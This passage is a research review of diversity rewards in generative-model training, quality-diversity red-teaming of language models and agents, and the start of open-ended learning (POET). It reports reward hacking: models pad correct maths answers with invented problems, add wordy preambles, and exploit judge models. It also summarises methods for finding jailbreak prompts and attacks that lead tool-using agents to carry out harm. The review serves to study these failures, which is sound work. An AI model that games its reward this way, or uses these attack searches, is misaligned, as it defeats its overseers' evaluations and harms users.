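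## Experiments that reward diversity in training generative models

Developers who train image or text generators with reinforcement learning usually score the outputs with a program or a reward model, a network that predicts which outputs people prefer. Both are proxies, and generators often learn to exploit them. Several recent methods also reward diversity, mainly to counter the loss of variety that this training causes.

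These experiments address the second question more directly than the robot experiments do, because their proxies have known faults and some of the studies also measure quality in ways that training did not reward. But they add a new risk, since the diversity measure is itself a proxy that the model can exploit.

### Image generators and legible text

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, trained an image generator, SD3.5-Medium, on two tasks. In the first, the prompt asks for an image that contains certain words, such as a storefront with a name on it. A text-recognition program reads the image, and the reward is

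R = max(1 − N/M, 0)

where M is the number of characters requested and N is the number of single-character edits needed to correct the text. A five-letter name with one wrong letter earns 0.8. The reward ignores the rest of the picture, and ordinary training produced legible words in noisy images with blurred backgrounds. The second task rewards images that contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, as judged by an object detector.

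The training algorithm, GRPO, generates a group of images for the same prompt and gives each one an advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Training makes images with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. GARDO adds diversity by changing the positive advantages:

dᵢ = minⱼ≠ᵢ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ))

new advantage = Aᵢ dᵢ if Aᵢ > 0, and Aᵢ otherwise

Here eᵢ is the embedding of image i, a list of numbers that a separate vision network uses to summarise it, and dᵢ is the distance to the most similar other image in the group. If two images both have an advantage of 1, and their cosine similarities to their nearest neighbours are 0.95 and 0.80, their new advantages are 0.05 and 0.20, so training reinforces the second image four times as strongly. Being unusual does not help an image with a below-average reward.

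He and colleagues describe this as amplifying the rewards of diverse images. But the formula as written multiplies most positive advantages by much less than 1 and leaves negative ones unchanged. Unless their code rescales the distances, part of the effect could come from weaker reinforcement overall.

GARDO's other part is a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from a reference model. Applying this penalty to every image slows learning, so GARDO applies it only to the most suspicious images, initially the top 10%. An image is suspicious if it scores higher than many others on the proxy but higher than few on two other reward models. If it outscores 95% of the batch on the proxy, and 30% and 40% on the other two, its suspicion score is 0.95 minus the average of 0.30 and 0.40, which is 0.60. GARDO also regularly replaces the reference with the current model, so that the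 penalty doesn't keep the model close to the original indefinitely.

### How much of the improvement comes from diversity

The study includes a version with the selective penalty but not the diversity part. In the table, HPSv3 is a model of human preferences that was not used in training, and higher scores are better.

| Version | Text task: proxy | Text task: HPSv3 | Text task: diversity | Object task: proxy | Object task: HPSv3 | Object task: diversity |
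|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.2 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Weak penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| Selective penalty | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.9 | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| Selective penalty and diversity | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

On the object task, the selective penalty raised HPSv3 by 1.88 points compared with training without a penalty, and the diversity part added another 0.66. On the text task, the gains were 1.11 and 0.53. Diversity accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the total improvement. Proxy scores were almost the same with and without the diversity part, so the extra quality didn't come from optimising the proxy less. This is fairly direct evidence that rewarding diversity can reduce exploitation.

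The evidence is still limited. The image-generation experiments added diversity only to a method that already had the penalty, and the table gives no error bars. On the text task, two other outside measures, PickScore and ClipScore, were the same with and without the diversity part, although both rose on the object task. Aesthetic and ImageReward aren't fully independent measures, because they also determine which images receive the penalty. No people rated the images, so a fault shared by all these preference models would go unnoticed.

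The weak penalty on every image gave the highest HPSv3 scores but lower proxy scores, so a developer who mainly wants to avoid exploits may do as well with a plain penalty. The full method also lost some of its protection with more training. On the text task, going from 600 to 1,400 steps raised the proxy score from 0.92 to 0.96 but lowered HPSv3 from 9.75 to 9.51, slightly below its value before training.

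Another test is more relevant to whether the search finds new solutions. He and colleagues trained models to draw between one and nine objects, then asked for ten. The full method succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 28% for training without a penalty, although both scored 77% on the training task. The test did not include the method without its diversity part, so the gain could come from either part of the method.

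### Correct answers followed by irrelevant text

A language model can always make an answer more unusual by adding to it, which makes a diversity reward easy to exploit. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, introduced a method called DQO. It samples k answers to each prompt x and maximises

Σᵢ r(x, yᵢ) + α log det(L) − β KL

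where r is the reward for an answer, α sets the weight of diversity and the last term is a penalty like GARDO's. The matrix L holds the similarity of every pair of answers, calculated from their embeddings. As in DvD, the determinant is zero if two answers are identical.

Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, DQO in practice uses det(L + γI), which adds γ to each answer's similarity to itself. For two answers with similarity s, this equals (1 + γ)² − s². With γ at 1, two identical answers give 3 and two unrelated ones give 4, so their logarithms differ by 0.29. With γ at 0.1, the values are 0.21 and 1.21, and their logarithms differ by 1.75, so diversity counts about six times as much.

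Giving diversity too much weight lowered quality and accuracy in the experiments. On a set of general instructions, lowering γ from 1 to 0.1 cut average quality from 6.56 to 3.44. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same change with α set to 2 cut accuracy from 76.7% to 63.5%.

With the right balance, the determinant produced variety. Chen and colleagues asked each model 100 times to recommend a city to visit. A model trained on reward alone named Tokyo 97 times. A model also rewarded for the average distance between its answers named New Orleans or Asheville 85 times, the clustering that DvD's determinant was designed to prevent. The DQO model named 11 cities, although Budapest made up 45 of its answers.

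The exploit appeared on GSM8K when the correctness reward depended only on the final answer. The model learned to add random or irrelevant text after solving the problem. In one example, it correctly worked out that a girl had 110 coins, then began an unrelated problem about the last digit of a sum of powers of five. The extra text didn't affect the correctness reward, but it made the answer differ more from the others.

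The diversity term created this exploit, since a reward for correctness alone does not favor such text. An accuracy score would not reveal the problem because the final answers are right, so someone has to read the whole response or score it in another way.

Chen and colleagues tried multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between the response and the prompt, so that unrelated text would add little to the reward. The model then added text that was superficially related. For example, after calculating that a man's lunches and breaks took up five hours, it invented and solved a second problem about how long he walked his dog.

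They did not see this behaviour when they replaced the correctness reward with a reward model that scored the whole response. That removes the loophole the model had used, but quality then depends on how accurately the reward model scores responses. For the general instructions, the same reward model provided both the training reward and the reported quality score, so the test can't detect answers that the reward model overrates.

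Those scores also vary between tables. DQO scores 5.92 in one and 6.56 in others under what appear to be the same settings. The difference is larger than DQO's 0.27-point lead over training on reward alone.

GSM8K provides a better check because its answers are either right or wrong. When DQO was trained with the reward model, adding the diversity term raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer in ten attempts from 87.9% to 91.2%, while single-attempt accuracy fell slightly, from 76.8% to 76.3%. The comparison doesn't include the reward model's scores for these answers, so it's unclear whether diversity brought those scores closer to actual correctness.

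### A bonus only for correct answers

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, kept the correctness reward and restricted the diversity bonus instead. Their method, DIVER, compares each answer with the others in its group in one or both of two ways:

textual diversity of i = average of 1 − BLEU(i, j) over the other answers j

equational diversity of i = number of formulas found only in i / number of formulas in i

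BLEU measures how many short sequences of words two texts share. If d is the diversity of an answer, its reward is

1 + λ · min(d, σ) if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

With the weight λ at 0.1 and the cap σ at 0.65, the largest possible bonus is 0.065. The cap stops the model from gaining further reward by making its answers even stranger. DIVER also reduces λ during training, so that the model explores early and focuses on accuracy later.

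Hu and colleagues tested the restriction to correct answers by removing it. When they gave the bonus to all answers, or only to wrong ones, responses became much longer and test accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty limited the growth, but accuracy stayed poor. They didn't test the cap and the fading separately, so the evidence for those two safeguards is weaker than for the restriction.

The small bonus has a larger effect than its size suggests, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If a group has four correct and four wrong answers and no bonuses, the rewards are 1 and 0, and the advantages are +1 and −1. If all eight answers are correct, and four have a bonus of 0.06 and four a bonus of 0.02, the advantages are again +1 and −1. The diversity bonus therefore determines the whole update on problems that the model already solves every time, however small λ is.

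The restriction also wouldn't rule out the padding that DQO produced, since a padded answer can still be correct. Padding could still increase the reward, but only up to the cap.

Hu and colleagues offer a proof that their unrestricted bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. They treat the bonus as a difference in diversity between successive states, but these differences add up to the diversity of the finished answer, which the model can increase. With λ at 2, a wrong answer with a diversity of 0.65 would earn about 1.3, while a correct answer identical to the others would earn 1. The model can therefore exploit the bonus despite the proof, and the experiment with unrestricted bonuses confirms that the bonus needs a safeguard.

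With a seven-billion-parameter model, the version of DIVER that used both measures averaged 43.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7% for the same algorithm without the bonus. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, it averaged 58.8%, compared with 55.2%. These gains are relevant to the first question because checking the final answer leaves a much smaller gap between the proxy and the goal than using a preference model does.

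It is less clear that greater diversity caused DIVER's gains. After training, the version without the bonus had higher textual diversity (0.81 against 0.70) and equational diversity (0.58 against 0.48), and it was also more diverse on two measures based on neural networks. DIVER may instead have encouraged more useful differences or improved exploration at an earlier stage.

### Gating diversity on quality

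Open-ended writing has no correct answer to use as a condition. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses a score from a reward model instead. Its method, MoDA, has a single language model answer each prompt in six numbered roles, with instructions as plain as "You are role 1". The reward for answer i is

λ₁ qᵢ + λ₂ gᵢ dᵢ + penalties

dᵢ = minⱼ≠ᵢ (1 − eᵢ · eⱼ) / 2

where dᵢ is the distance to the most similar answer from another role. The term qᵢ rewards quality but levels off at high scores. The gate gᵢ is 1 if the reward model's score for the answer reaches a threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. To set the threshold for each prompt, the original model writes five answers, which the reward model scores:

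τ = lowest score + a · (highest score − average score)

If the scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a is 0.5, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. An answer that scores 2.9 earns no diversity reward, while one that scores 3.1 earns all of it. SMERL's threshold is similar, but MoDA's can lie below the original model's average. MoDA's threshold is meant to exclude bad answers, and the quality term has to reward better ones.

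The penalties apply to excessive length, answers in the wrong language, bad formatting and mentions of the role labels. They target tricks that make answers look different without making them more useful. The gate isn't always enough by itself. Without the language penalty, quality dropped in some cases because the model mixed languages.

*Forty Shades of Blue* compares the full method with simpler rewards on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Training for diversity alone gave the most varied answers but the lowest accuracy without roles, and accuracy collapsed when the model answered in its roles. A weighted sum of quality and diversity, without a gate, added little variety at a weight of 1 and much more at weights of 10 and 100, but these higher weights reduced accuracy in the roles. The gated version was more accurate than all the others, including one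 that rewarded quality alone.

The headline results for the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B are weaker than they look. Diversity on open-ended prompts rose from 0.13 to 0.48, and average benchmark accuracy rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. Diversity was measured on answers given in the roles and accuracy on answers given without them, so the accuracy gain isn't evidence that the varied answers were good. More than four-fifths of that gain came from two of the seven benchmarks, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA.

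Other tests scored the varied answers themselves. Quality rose from 4.58 to 5.47 on NoveltyBench, a test of varied writing, but fell slightly on two tests of scientific ideas. When the model could reason before answering, its diversity on NoveltyBench rose from 0.26 to 0.80, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

A second language model, GLM-4-9B, learned to begin its answers with needless preambles such as "As a model...", because the reward model gives higher scores to wordy answers. None of the safeguards stopped this. Removing the preambles raised GLM-4-9B's NoveltyBench quality score from 2.74 to 3.30, still well below the 4.14 it had before training. A gate can't block an exploit that raises the score it checks, because the exploit makes answers more likely to pass.

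### What each safeguard blocks

| Safeguard | What it blocks | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity changes only positive advantages (GARDO) | Unusual images with below-average rewards | Unusual images that score high by exploiting the proxy |
| Similarity to the prompt (DQO) | Text with no connection to the question | Padding on a related subject |
| Reward model for the whole response (DQO) | Text that a check of the final answer ignores | Anything that the reward model overrates |
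| Bonus only for correct answers (DIVER) | Varied wrong answers, and rambling that earns a bonus without solving the problem | Padding around a correct answer |
| Cap on the bonus (DIVER) | Extra reward for extreme differences | Meaningless differences below the cap |
| Fading the bonus (DIVER) | Much of the pressure for variety late in training | Habits learned while the bonus was large |
| Quality gate (MoDA) | Malformed or off-topic answers with low scores | Exploits of the reward model behind the gate |
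| Penalties for known tricks (MoDA) | Excess length, language switching and role labels | Tricks that nobody anticipated, or mild versions of known ones |

Most of these safeguards keep the diversity reward from reducing quality, but they do little about faults in the quality score itself. GARDO's selective penalty addresses such faults by targeting outputs where the proxy's score conflicts with those of other reward models, but it isn't part of the diversity reward.

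### Where a model's ratings and human ratings differ

A language model can rate both quality and diversity, as the judge does in the archive of contest invitations. In a small test with 18 prompts, Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's diversity ratings with those of a group of people. For each prompt, the model and the people rated from 0 to 1 how strongly they found four answers from the DQO model more diverse than four from a model trained on reward alone.

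GPT-4o-mini and people both favoured DQO overall. GPT-4o-mini favoured it on 16 prompts, with an average score of 0.67, and people favoured it on 17, with an average of 0.66. They agreed much less about individual prompts. On one, GPT-4o-mini's score was 0.80 and the people's was 0.51, close to a tie. On another, the scores were 0.90 and 0.65.

Chen and colleagues call the two sets of ratings highly correlated, but the correlation calculated from their published scores is only about 0.41, which could be due to chance with so few prompts. A judge like this may be good enough to compare two models on average but still risky as a training reward, because selection favours the outputs the judge overrates.

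The test covers only diversity. To assess quality, Hu and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, to rank answers from five models by completeness, logic, relevance and efficiency. DIVER ranked first or tied for first in 76.4% of cases, compared with 21.1% for the same algorithm without the bonus. That gap is large given that DIVER's accuracy was only 2.4 percentage points higher. Without human ratings, there is no way to tell whether it reflects better reasoning that accuracy doesn't capture or just the judge's bias toward DIVER's style.

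### Comparisons that change only diversity

A preliminary experiment by Hu and colleagues is the cleanest test of diversity in these studies. The model wrote twice as many answers to each problem as training needed. One run trained on the most diverse half and another on the least diverse half, with the same reward and amount of computation. The run trained on the more diverse answers scored 1.8 points higher on mathematics and 2.6 points higher on other subjects. This supports the idea that diversity aids exploration, although choosing answers by diversity may also have changed the mix of right and wrong ones. The reward was again a check of the final answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about exploits.

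He and colleagues tested GARDO's diversity part alone on a toy problem where a small network generates points and several separate clusters earn a high reward. Ordinary training barely improved with a strong KL penalty and collapsed onto few clusters with a weak one. Adding the diversity part let training find several clusters, including one that was only a tenth as probable as the others under the original model. But the reward in this problem was the real goal, so the experiment tests only premature convergence.

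*Forty Shades of Blue* compares gated diversity with quality alone, training with a faulty reward model and testing on separate benchmarks. But higher accuracy on those benchmarks could have causes other than less exploitation of the reward model. Distinguishing between these explanations would also require knowing how highly the reward model scored each version's answers.

None of the four studies varies diversity alone under a faulty reward and has people judge the quality of the results. GARDO's comparison comes closest, but it uses preference models instead of people and includes the selective penalty in both versions. A more direct experiment would train four models, one with neither the penalty nor the diversity component, one with only the penalty, one with only the diversity component, and one with both. People would then rate outputs from versions with equal proxy scores.

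## Red-teaming studies

Red-teaming is the search for inputs that make a model misbehave, so that its developers can fix the faults. In the studies below, the solutions are prompts, and the objective is usually how harmful a judge rates the model's response. A prompt succeeds if it draws out a harmful response. An exploit is a prompt that the judge counts as a success even though the response is harmless.

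A search for the single most effective prompt tends to return variations on one idea. If one family of prompts succeeds 90% of the time and an unrelated family 60%, a method that favours high scorers draws more and more of its attempts from the first family. Developers who then train the model to resist the first family may leave it vulnerable to the second.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, measured this narrowing. They took a language model that writes attack prompts and trained it with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, to raise the harm score. They sorted its prompts into 154 combinations of harm and style. Training raised the average score in the filled combinations but lowered the share that were filled, from 60% to 58% against one target model, from 69% to 58% against a second and from 73% to 68% against a third.

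An archive limits premature convergence by changing which prompts compete. Its two dimensions are usually risk category, such as fraud or self-harm, and attack style, such as role play or slang. A role-play prompt about fraud then competes only with other role-play prompts about fraud.

### Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, describe their method as the first to apply quality-diversity search to attacks on language models. It adapts MAP-Elites to an archive of ten risk categories by ten styles:

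1. Draw a stored prompt at random, and choose a cell for its offspring, with odds that favour cells where attacks still do badly.
2. Ask one language model, the mutator, to rewrite the prompt for the new risk category and then for the new style.
3. Discard the rewrite if its wording is too close to the original.
4. Give the rewrite to the target, the model under test.
5. Ask another language model, the judge, whether this response is more harmful than the response to the prompt already in the cell. Keep the prompt that drew the more harmful one.

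Unlike plain MAP-Elites, Rainbow Teaming stores each prompt in the cell it instructed the mutator to target, because a classifier might mislabel the prompt. A prompt may therefore not match its cell's label if the mutator followed the instruction poorly.

After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4, which took no part in the search, judged about 92% of the stored prompts successful against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% successful against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Two simpler versions, one that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that rewrote prompts only within their own cells, did worse against Llama 2. These results are relevant to premature convergence because they suggest that a prompt for one kind of harm can be a stepping stone to a prompt for another.

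The coverage figures come from a separate experiment, a search for trivia questions that the target would answer wrongly. Rainbow Teaming filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% for a version that wrote every question from scratch. Its average objective value was also higher, at 0.91 compared with 0.79.

When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the third step, the success rate against Llama 2 rose from 92% to 99%, but self-BLEU, which measures how much wording the prompts share, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search had begun to reuse its most effective prompts in many cells. An archive can therefore be full and have a high success rate even when many of its prompts are closely related.

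### Retraining on the failures found

A developer can use the stored prompts as training data. Samvelyan and colleagues built 15 archives against Llama 2 7B, with 1,500 prompts in total. They trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 archives and tested it on the 300 prompts from the other three. The success rate of those 300 prompts, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 92% to 0.3%, while the model's scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point.

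However, when they ran the search again on the retrained model, it reached a success rate of 39%. The 300 test prompts came from the same search against the original model as the training prompts, so the two sets were probably very similar. A new search can adapt to the retrained model, so 39% is the better estimate of how exposed that model remained.

Retraining also cut the success rate of PAIR, a method that refines prompts for one specified request at a time, from 14% to zero. Samvelyan and colleagues expect further rounds of search and retraining to help more, but they ran only one. They also didn't retrain a second model on an equally large but less varied set of prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the variety of the data.

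### Generators, agents and strategies

Later studies changed what the search evolves or how it separates kinds of attack. Wang and colleagues' method, QDRT, trains several models to write prompts. *T-MAP* (2026) attacks agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email and web browsers. In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, Mitra (2026) evolves combinations of broad strategies, which a program turns into prompts. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) use species instead of a grid.

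| Study | Main targets | Budget | Compared with | Measures of diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B | 5,000 training steps, five runs | Two other trained generators, Rainbow Teaming and a variant of it | Share of 154 cells filled, QD score |
| *T-MAP* | GPT-5-mini with five sets of tools | 300 prompts per set of tools | Four simpler searches, one modelled on Rainbow Teaming | Distinct sequences of tool use, similarity of wording and meaning |
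| Mitra | GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Devstral-small-2 | 30 candidates for 30 generations (20 for Devstral) | No search without an archive | Share of 216 cells filled |
| Shelar and Desell | Llama 3.1 8B | 2,000 prompts per run, ten runs | The same kind of search without species | Distance between the 50 best prompts, species and topics |

QDRT rewards a prompt x for matching a requested risk category c and style s as well as for causing harm:

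reward = average over responses y of P(c | x, y) · P(s | x) · harm(x, y)

The first two factors in the reward are the probabilities that judge models assign to the requested category and style. If a response has a harm score of 0.9, but the judges assign 0.8 to the category and 0.5 to the style, the reward is 0.36. An effective prompt of the wrong kind therefore receives a low reward. Each of four generators covers some of the styles, and the generators learn from an archive that stores prompts of each kind.

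Against Llama 3.1 8B, QDRT filled 96% of the cells, compared with 74% for the best rival generator, 58% for REINFORCE and 40% for Rainbow Teaming. QDRT also had a higher QD score than the best rival (102.2 against 80.2) because it filled more cells. The average harm score per filled cell was almost the same (about 0.69 against 0.70), though the additional cells may well have been the harder ones.

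The comparison favours QDRT because its training reward uses the same categories as the coverage measure, while the rival generators were trained without them. Rainbow Teaming also started from weaker prompts than the trained generators. The result shows that rewarding named categories helps a search cover them, which is useful but fairly unsurprising.

An agent's harmful actions matter more than its harmful replies, so *T-MAP* distinguishes attacks that the agent refused, that ended in an error, that partly succeeded, and that led the agent to carry out the harm in full. Its archive crosses eight risk categories with eight attack styles. Before each rewrite, a language model analyses why the parent prompt worked and why the prompt in the chosen cell fell short. The search also records which tool calls have succeeded after which others.

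| Search | Stored prompts that fully realised the harm | Stored prompts refused | Distinct successful tool sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt per cell | 1.9% | 87.8% | 1.2 |
| Repeated independent attempts | 10.0% | 63.1% | 6.0 |
| Refinement within each cell | 15.6% | 50.3% | 9.2 |
| Archive modelled on Rainbow Teaming | 32.5% | 23.1% | 12.8 |
| *T-MAP* | 57.8% | 12.5% | 21.8 |

The third and fourth rows best show the value of an archive. The search modelled on Rainbow Teaming succeeded twice as often as refinement within a cell because it could carry a good prompt into another cell. It did so without feedback from the agent's actions, which refinement within a cell uses. *T-MAP* also has an archive, so the gap between it and the search modelled on Rainbow Teaming measures the benefit of the extra feedback. *T-MAP* found about 1.7 times as many distinct tool sequences as that search,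 roughly in line with its success rate, which was 1.8 times as high.

These tests took place in isolated environments. Deployed agents often have permission checks and ask the user to confirm an action, so the same prompts might do less harm in practice.

Mitra's study is much smaller. Its descriptor combines six strategies, six ways of encoding the text and six ranges of prompt length. The search filled 36 of the 216 cells, but some of the rest may be impossible to fill because a program assembles each prompt from templates of limited length. The best scores were 1.0 for Devstral, 0.8 for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, and 0.4 for Claude, and different strategies worked best on different models. The study had no comparison search, so its results can't show that the archive found more kinds of failure than a simpler method would have.

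The study illustrates how a flat score can stall an archive. Claude's responses all received the same middling score, so selection had no basis for preferring one stored attack over another. Mitra therefore doesn't claim that Claude would withstand a larger search.

### Generators with a curiosity bonus

Reinforcement learning can also train a generator to produce varied prompts without a grid. In red-teaming, the generator usually maximises the harm score minus a KL penalty. A curiosity bonus adds a reward for prompts unlike those the generator has already written, which brings the idea of novelty search into training.

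Some red-teaming methods reward a prompt generator for novelty as well as harm. Suppose a familiar prompt scores 0.9 for harm and 0 for novelty, while an unfamiliar one scores 0.6 and 0.5. If the two scores count equally, the unfamiliar prompt totals 1.1 and the familiar one 0.9. As the generator repeats the unfamiliar prompt, its novelty falls and the advantage disappears. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Hong and colleagues as an example. They write that such methods usually measure novelty by overlap in short word sequences or by distance between embeddings, and that the added variety has reduced attack success.

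QDRT hasn't been shown to outperform curiosity bonuses, because Wang and colleagues didn't compare the two. They tested it against GFlowNets instead, reasoning that these had already shown greater diversity, and GFlowNets were the best rival generator in their tests. A GFlowNet learns to generate prompts with probability proportional to their reward. Two equally large families of prompts with rewards of 0.9 and 0.6 would therefore appear in the ratio 3 to 2, much as fitness sharing divides a population between two peaks.

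The two approaches also have different weaknesses. A curiosity bonus can reward a kind of failure that nobody thought to name, but it can also reward a paraphrase because its embedding is new. A grid has no cell for an unnamed kind of failure, but it rewards a paraphrase within a cell only if the paraphrase scores higher.

### Fooling the judge

The clearest evidence about exploits comes from a test in which Samvelyan and colleagues kept the archive but replaced the pairwise judge with a score. The score was the probability that the response was unsafe according to Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe text. This version had a higher success rate than the original method according to Llama Guard but a lower one according to GPT-4, and its prompts were worse on inspection. The search had exploited Llama Guard even though the archive kept a hundred kinds of prompt.

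The scoring version also soon reached the maximum score of 1.0 and almost stopped updating its archive, while the pairwise version kept finding improvements. Pairwise comparison may well be harder to exploit, but the two versions also used different judge models, so the format may not explain the whole difference. A search can still exploit a pairwise judge that consistently prefers responses that merely sound dangerous.

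Several of the other studies measure success with the same judge that guided the search. In QDRT, for example, Llama Guard 3 provided both the training reward and the reported harm scores, so the results could include exploits of the kind that evaluation with GPT-4 revealed in Rainbow Teaming. Wang and colleagues had another model relabel the attack styles, and QDRT kept its lead, but they left the harm scores unchanged.

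Human checks are few and mostly small:

| Study | What people checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Samvelyan and colleagues, safety | 100 prompts with their responses, rated by four of the researchers | People agreed with GPT-4 on 81%, with Llama Guard on 78% and with one another on 83% |
| Samvelyan and colleagues, cybersecurity | Archives for four targets, rated by experts | Success of 80% to 94%, against 100% from the automated judge |
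| *T-MAP* | 96 records of agents' actions, rated by graduate students | Correlation of 0.83 with the judge |
| Mitra | 50 responses | The judge misclassified about 12% |
| Wang and colleagues | No human ratings of harm | – |
| Shelar and Desell | Topics of prompts, with no human ratings of harm | – |

The cybersecurity result is the most worrying of these. The search used the same kind of automated judge that later rated every stored prompt a success, but experts rejected 6% to 20% of them. Ordinary errors by the judge may explain part of that gap, but selection also favours prompts that the judge wrongly rates as successful. The safety check is more reassuring because neither GPT-4 nor Llama Guard was used to choose which prompts to store.

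In *T-MAP*, other language models agreed with the judge more closely than people did, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. Models may share mistakes that people don't make, so a second model is a weaker check than the high correlations suggest. Mitra's judge looked only for refusal phrases. Its errors were mainly evasive answers scored as refusals, and it scored no refusal in the sample as compliance. But the prompts asked for unspecified harm, so a high score shows that the model complied and is little evidence of how dangerous its answer was.

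The choice of judge can also greatly change how vulnerable a target model appears. In a test with 100 specified harmful requests, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 41 according to Llama Guard but on 7 according to the benchmark's own classifier. PAIR, using the same model to write prompts, succeeded on 11 and 1 respectively, so Rainbow Teaming did better under both judges.

### Failures that the categories miss

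Coverage measures how much of the designer's grid a search has filled. QDRT's 96% refers to a grid of 14 risk categories and 11 styles, and would be no lower if the target had a weakness in a risk category that nobody had listed. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are fixed and suggest that later methods discover new ones automatically. Coverage figures from different studies also aren't comparable, because each study uses its own grid.

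A full grid can also exaggerate variety within the list. *T-MAP* notes that, with agents, a search could fill most of the archive by describing one sequence of tool calls in different styles. Counting distinct successful sequences reveals this, because the count depends on what the agent did rather than how the prompt was worded.

Species avoid the need for a list, but they depend on a measure of similarity. Shelar and Desell compared two. One uses the distance between embeddings, and the other uses a model's estimate of whether each prompt implies the other:

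dissimilarity of p and q = 1 − ½ [P(p implies q) + P(q implies p)]

They combined each measure with two ways of forming species. Leader-based grouping puts a prompt in a species when the prompt is close to that species' best member. Density-based grouping can link prompts in a chain, so A and C can share a species if both resemble B, even when they don't resemble each other.

| Similarity measure | Grouping | Median number of species | Median score of the 50 best prompts |
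|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Leader | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings | Density | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication | Leader | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Implication | Density | 2 | 0.80 |
| None | None | – | 0.60 |

The fourth version kept nearly all its grouped prompts in one species and still tied for the highest score, so the number of species does not reliably indicate how well the search did. Scores varied widely between runs, and the 95% interval for the advantage of density-based grouping includes zero under both similarity measures. The 50 best prompts became more alike during the search in every version, so forming species did not prevent this loss of diversity.

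The choice of measure had a clearer effect on which topics survived. With embeddings, density-based grouping had 21 species scoring above 0.9, spread over 20 topics. With implication, it had 70 ungrouped prompts above that score, but they came from seven topics, and 34 of them descended from a single starting prompt. A developer who looked only at the highest scores would see no difference between the two searches.

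### From finding failures to preventing exploits

Together, these studies give fairly good evidence that an archive helps a search find many named kinds of failure. The evidence is strongest where studies compared the archive with a method that used the same mutator and judge but couldn't carry prompts between cells. It is weaker for variety beyond the named kinds, because assessing that variety requires separate measures and human inspection.

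Red-teaming studies leave the second question largely untested because they attack models whose training has already finished. A user persuading a model to give harmful advice is different from a model learning during training to raise a faulty reward. Rainbow Teaming retrained its target to refuse certain prompts, but it didn't give the target a faulty reward and measure whether the stored failures made the target less likely to exploit it.

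Developers could use the same kind of search to find answers that a reward model overrates, with cells for different subjects and kinds of answer. They would need an independent judgement of each answer during the search to tell overrated answers from good ones. They could then correct the reward model with the overrated examples, use it to train a new model and have people rate the results.

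## Open-ended learning experiments

An open-ended learning system keeps producing new tasks, new agents or both, with no final goal and without the predefined grid that red-teaming searches usually fill. It stores these tasks and agents so that later ones can build on them. For example, a simulated walker that can step over a low stump may be a starting point for one that clears a high stump.

An open-ended learning system can stagnate in two ways. Its agents can get stuck on tasks they could in principle solve, which is ordinary premature convergence. The tasks can also stop becoming harder or more varied.

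### POET: obstacle courses paired with walkers

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) used a single run both to create obstacle courses and to train walkers to cross them. The walker is a simulated two-legged robot in a two-dimensional world. A short list of numbers describes each course's features, including the width of its gaps, the height of its stumps and the roughness of its ground. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

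POET starts with flat ground and one untrained walker, then repeats these steps:

1. Create courses: at regular intervals, make up to 512 altered copies of courses whose walkers score at least 200. Each copy starts with its parent's walker.
2. Filter: discard a new course if that walker scores below 50 on it (too hard) or above 300 (too easy).
3. Rank: put the courses with the highest novelty scores first, comparing each course's numbers with those of the five most similar courses, past or present.
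4. Admit: try the other walkers on each new course, keep the best one, and check the limits of 50 and 300 again. Add courses that pass until the quota is full, and remove the oldest if there are more than 20.
5. Train: improve every walker slightly on its own course with an evolution strategy.
6. Transfer: at regular intervals, try every walker on every other course, both as it is and after one training step there. If a visitor beats the resident, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

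The limits in the second step keep the courses just beyond the walkers' current ability. An earlier algorithm, minimal criterion coevolution, admitted a maze only if an existing agent could already solve it. POET also admits courses that no walker can finish yet, as long as a walker scores at least 50, which suggests that training will help.

### Direct training on the same courses

Wang and colleagues used POET's evolution strategy to train new walkers from scratch on each of five courses that POET had created and solved. POET's own walkers scored above 230 on all five.

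| Course | Best score in five direct runs |
|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Very rough ground | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Very high steps | 24.0 |
| Gaps and stumps on rough ground | 19.2 |

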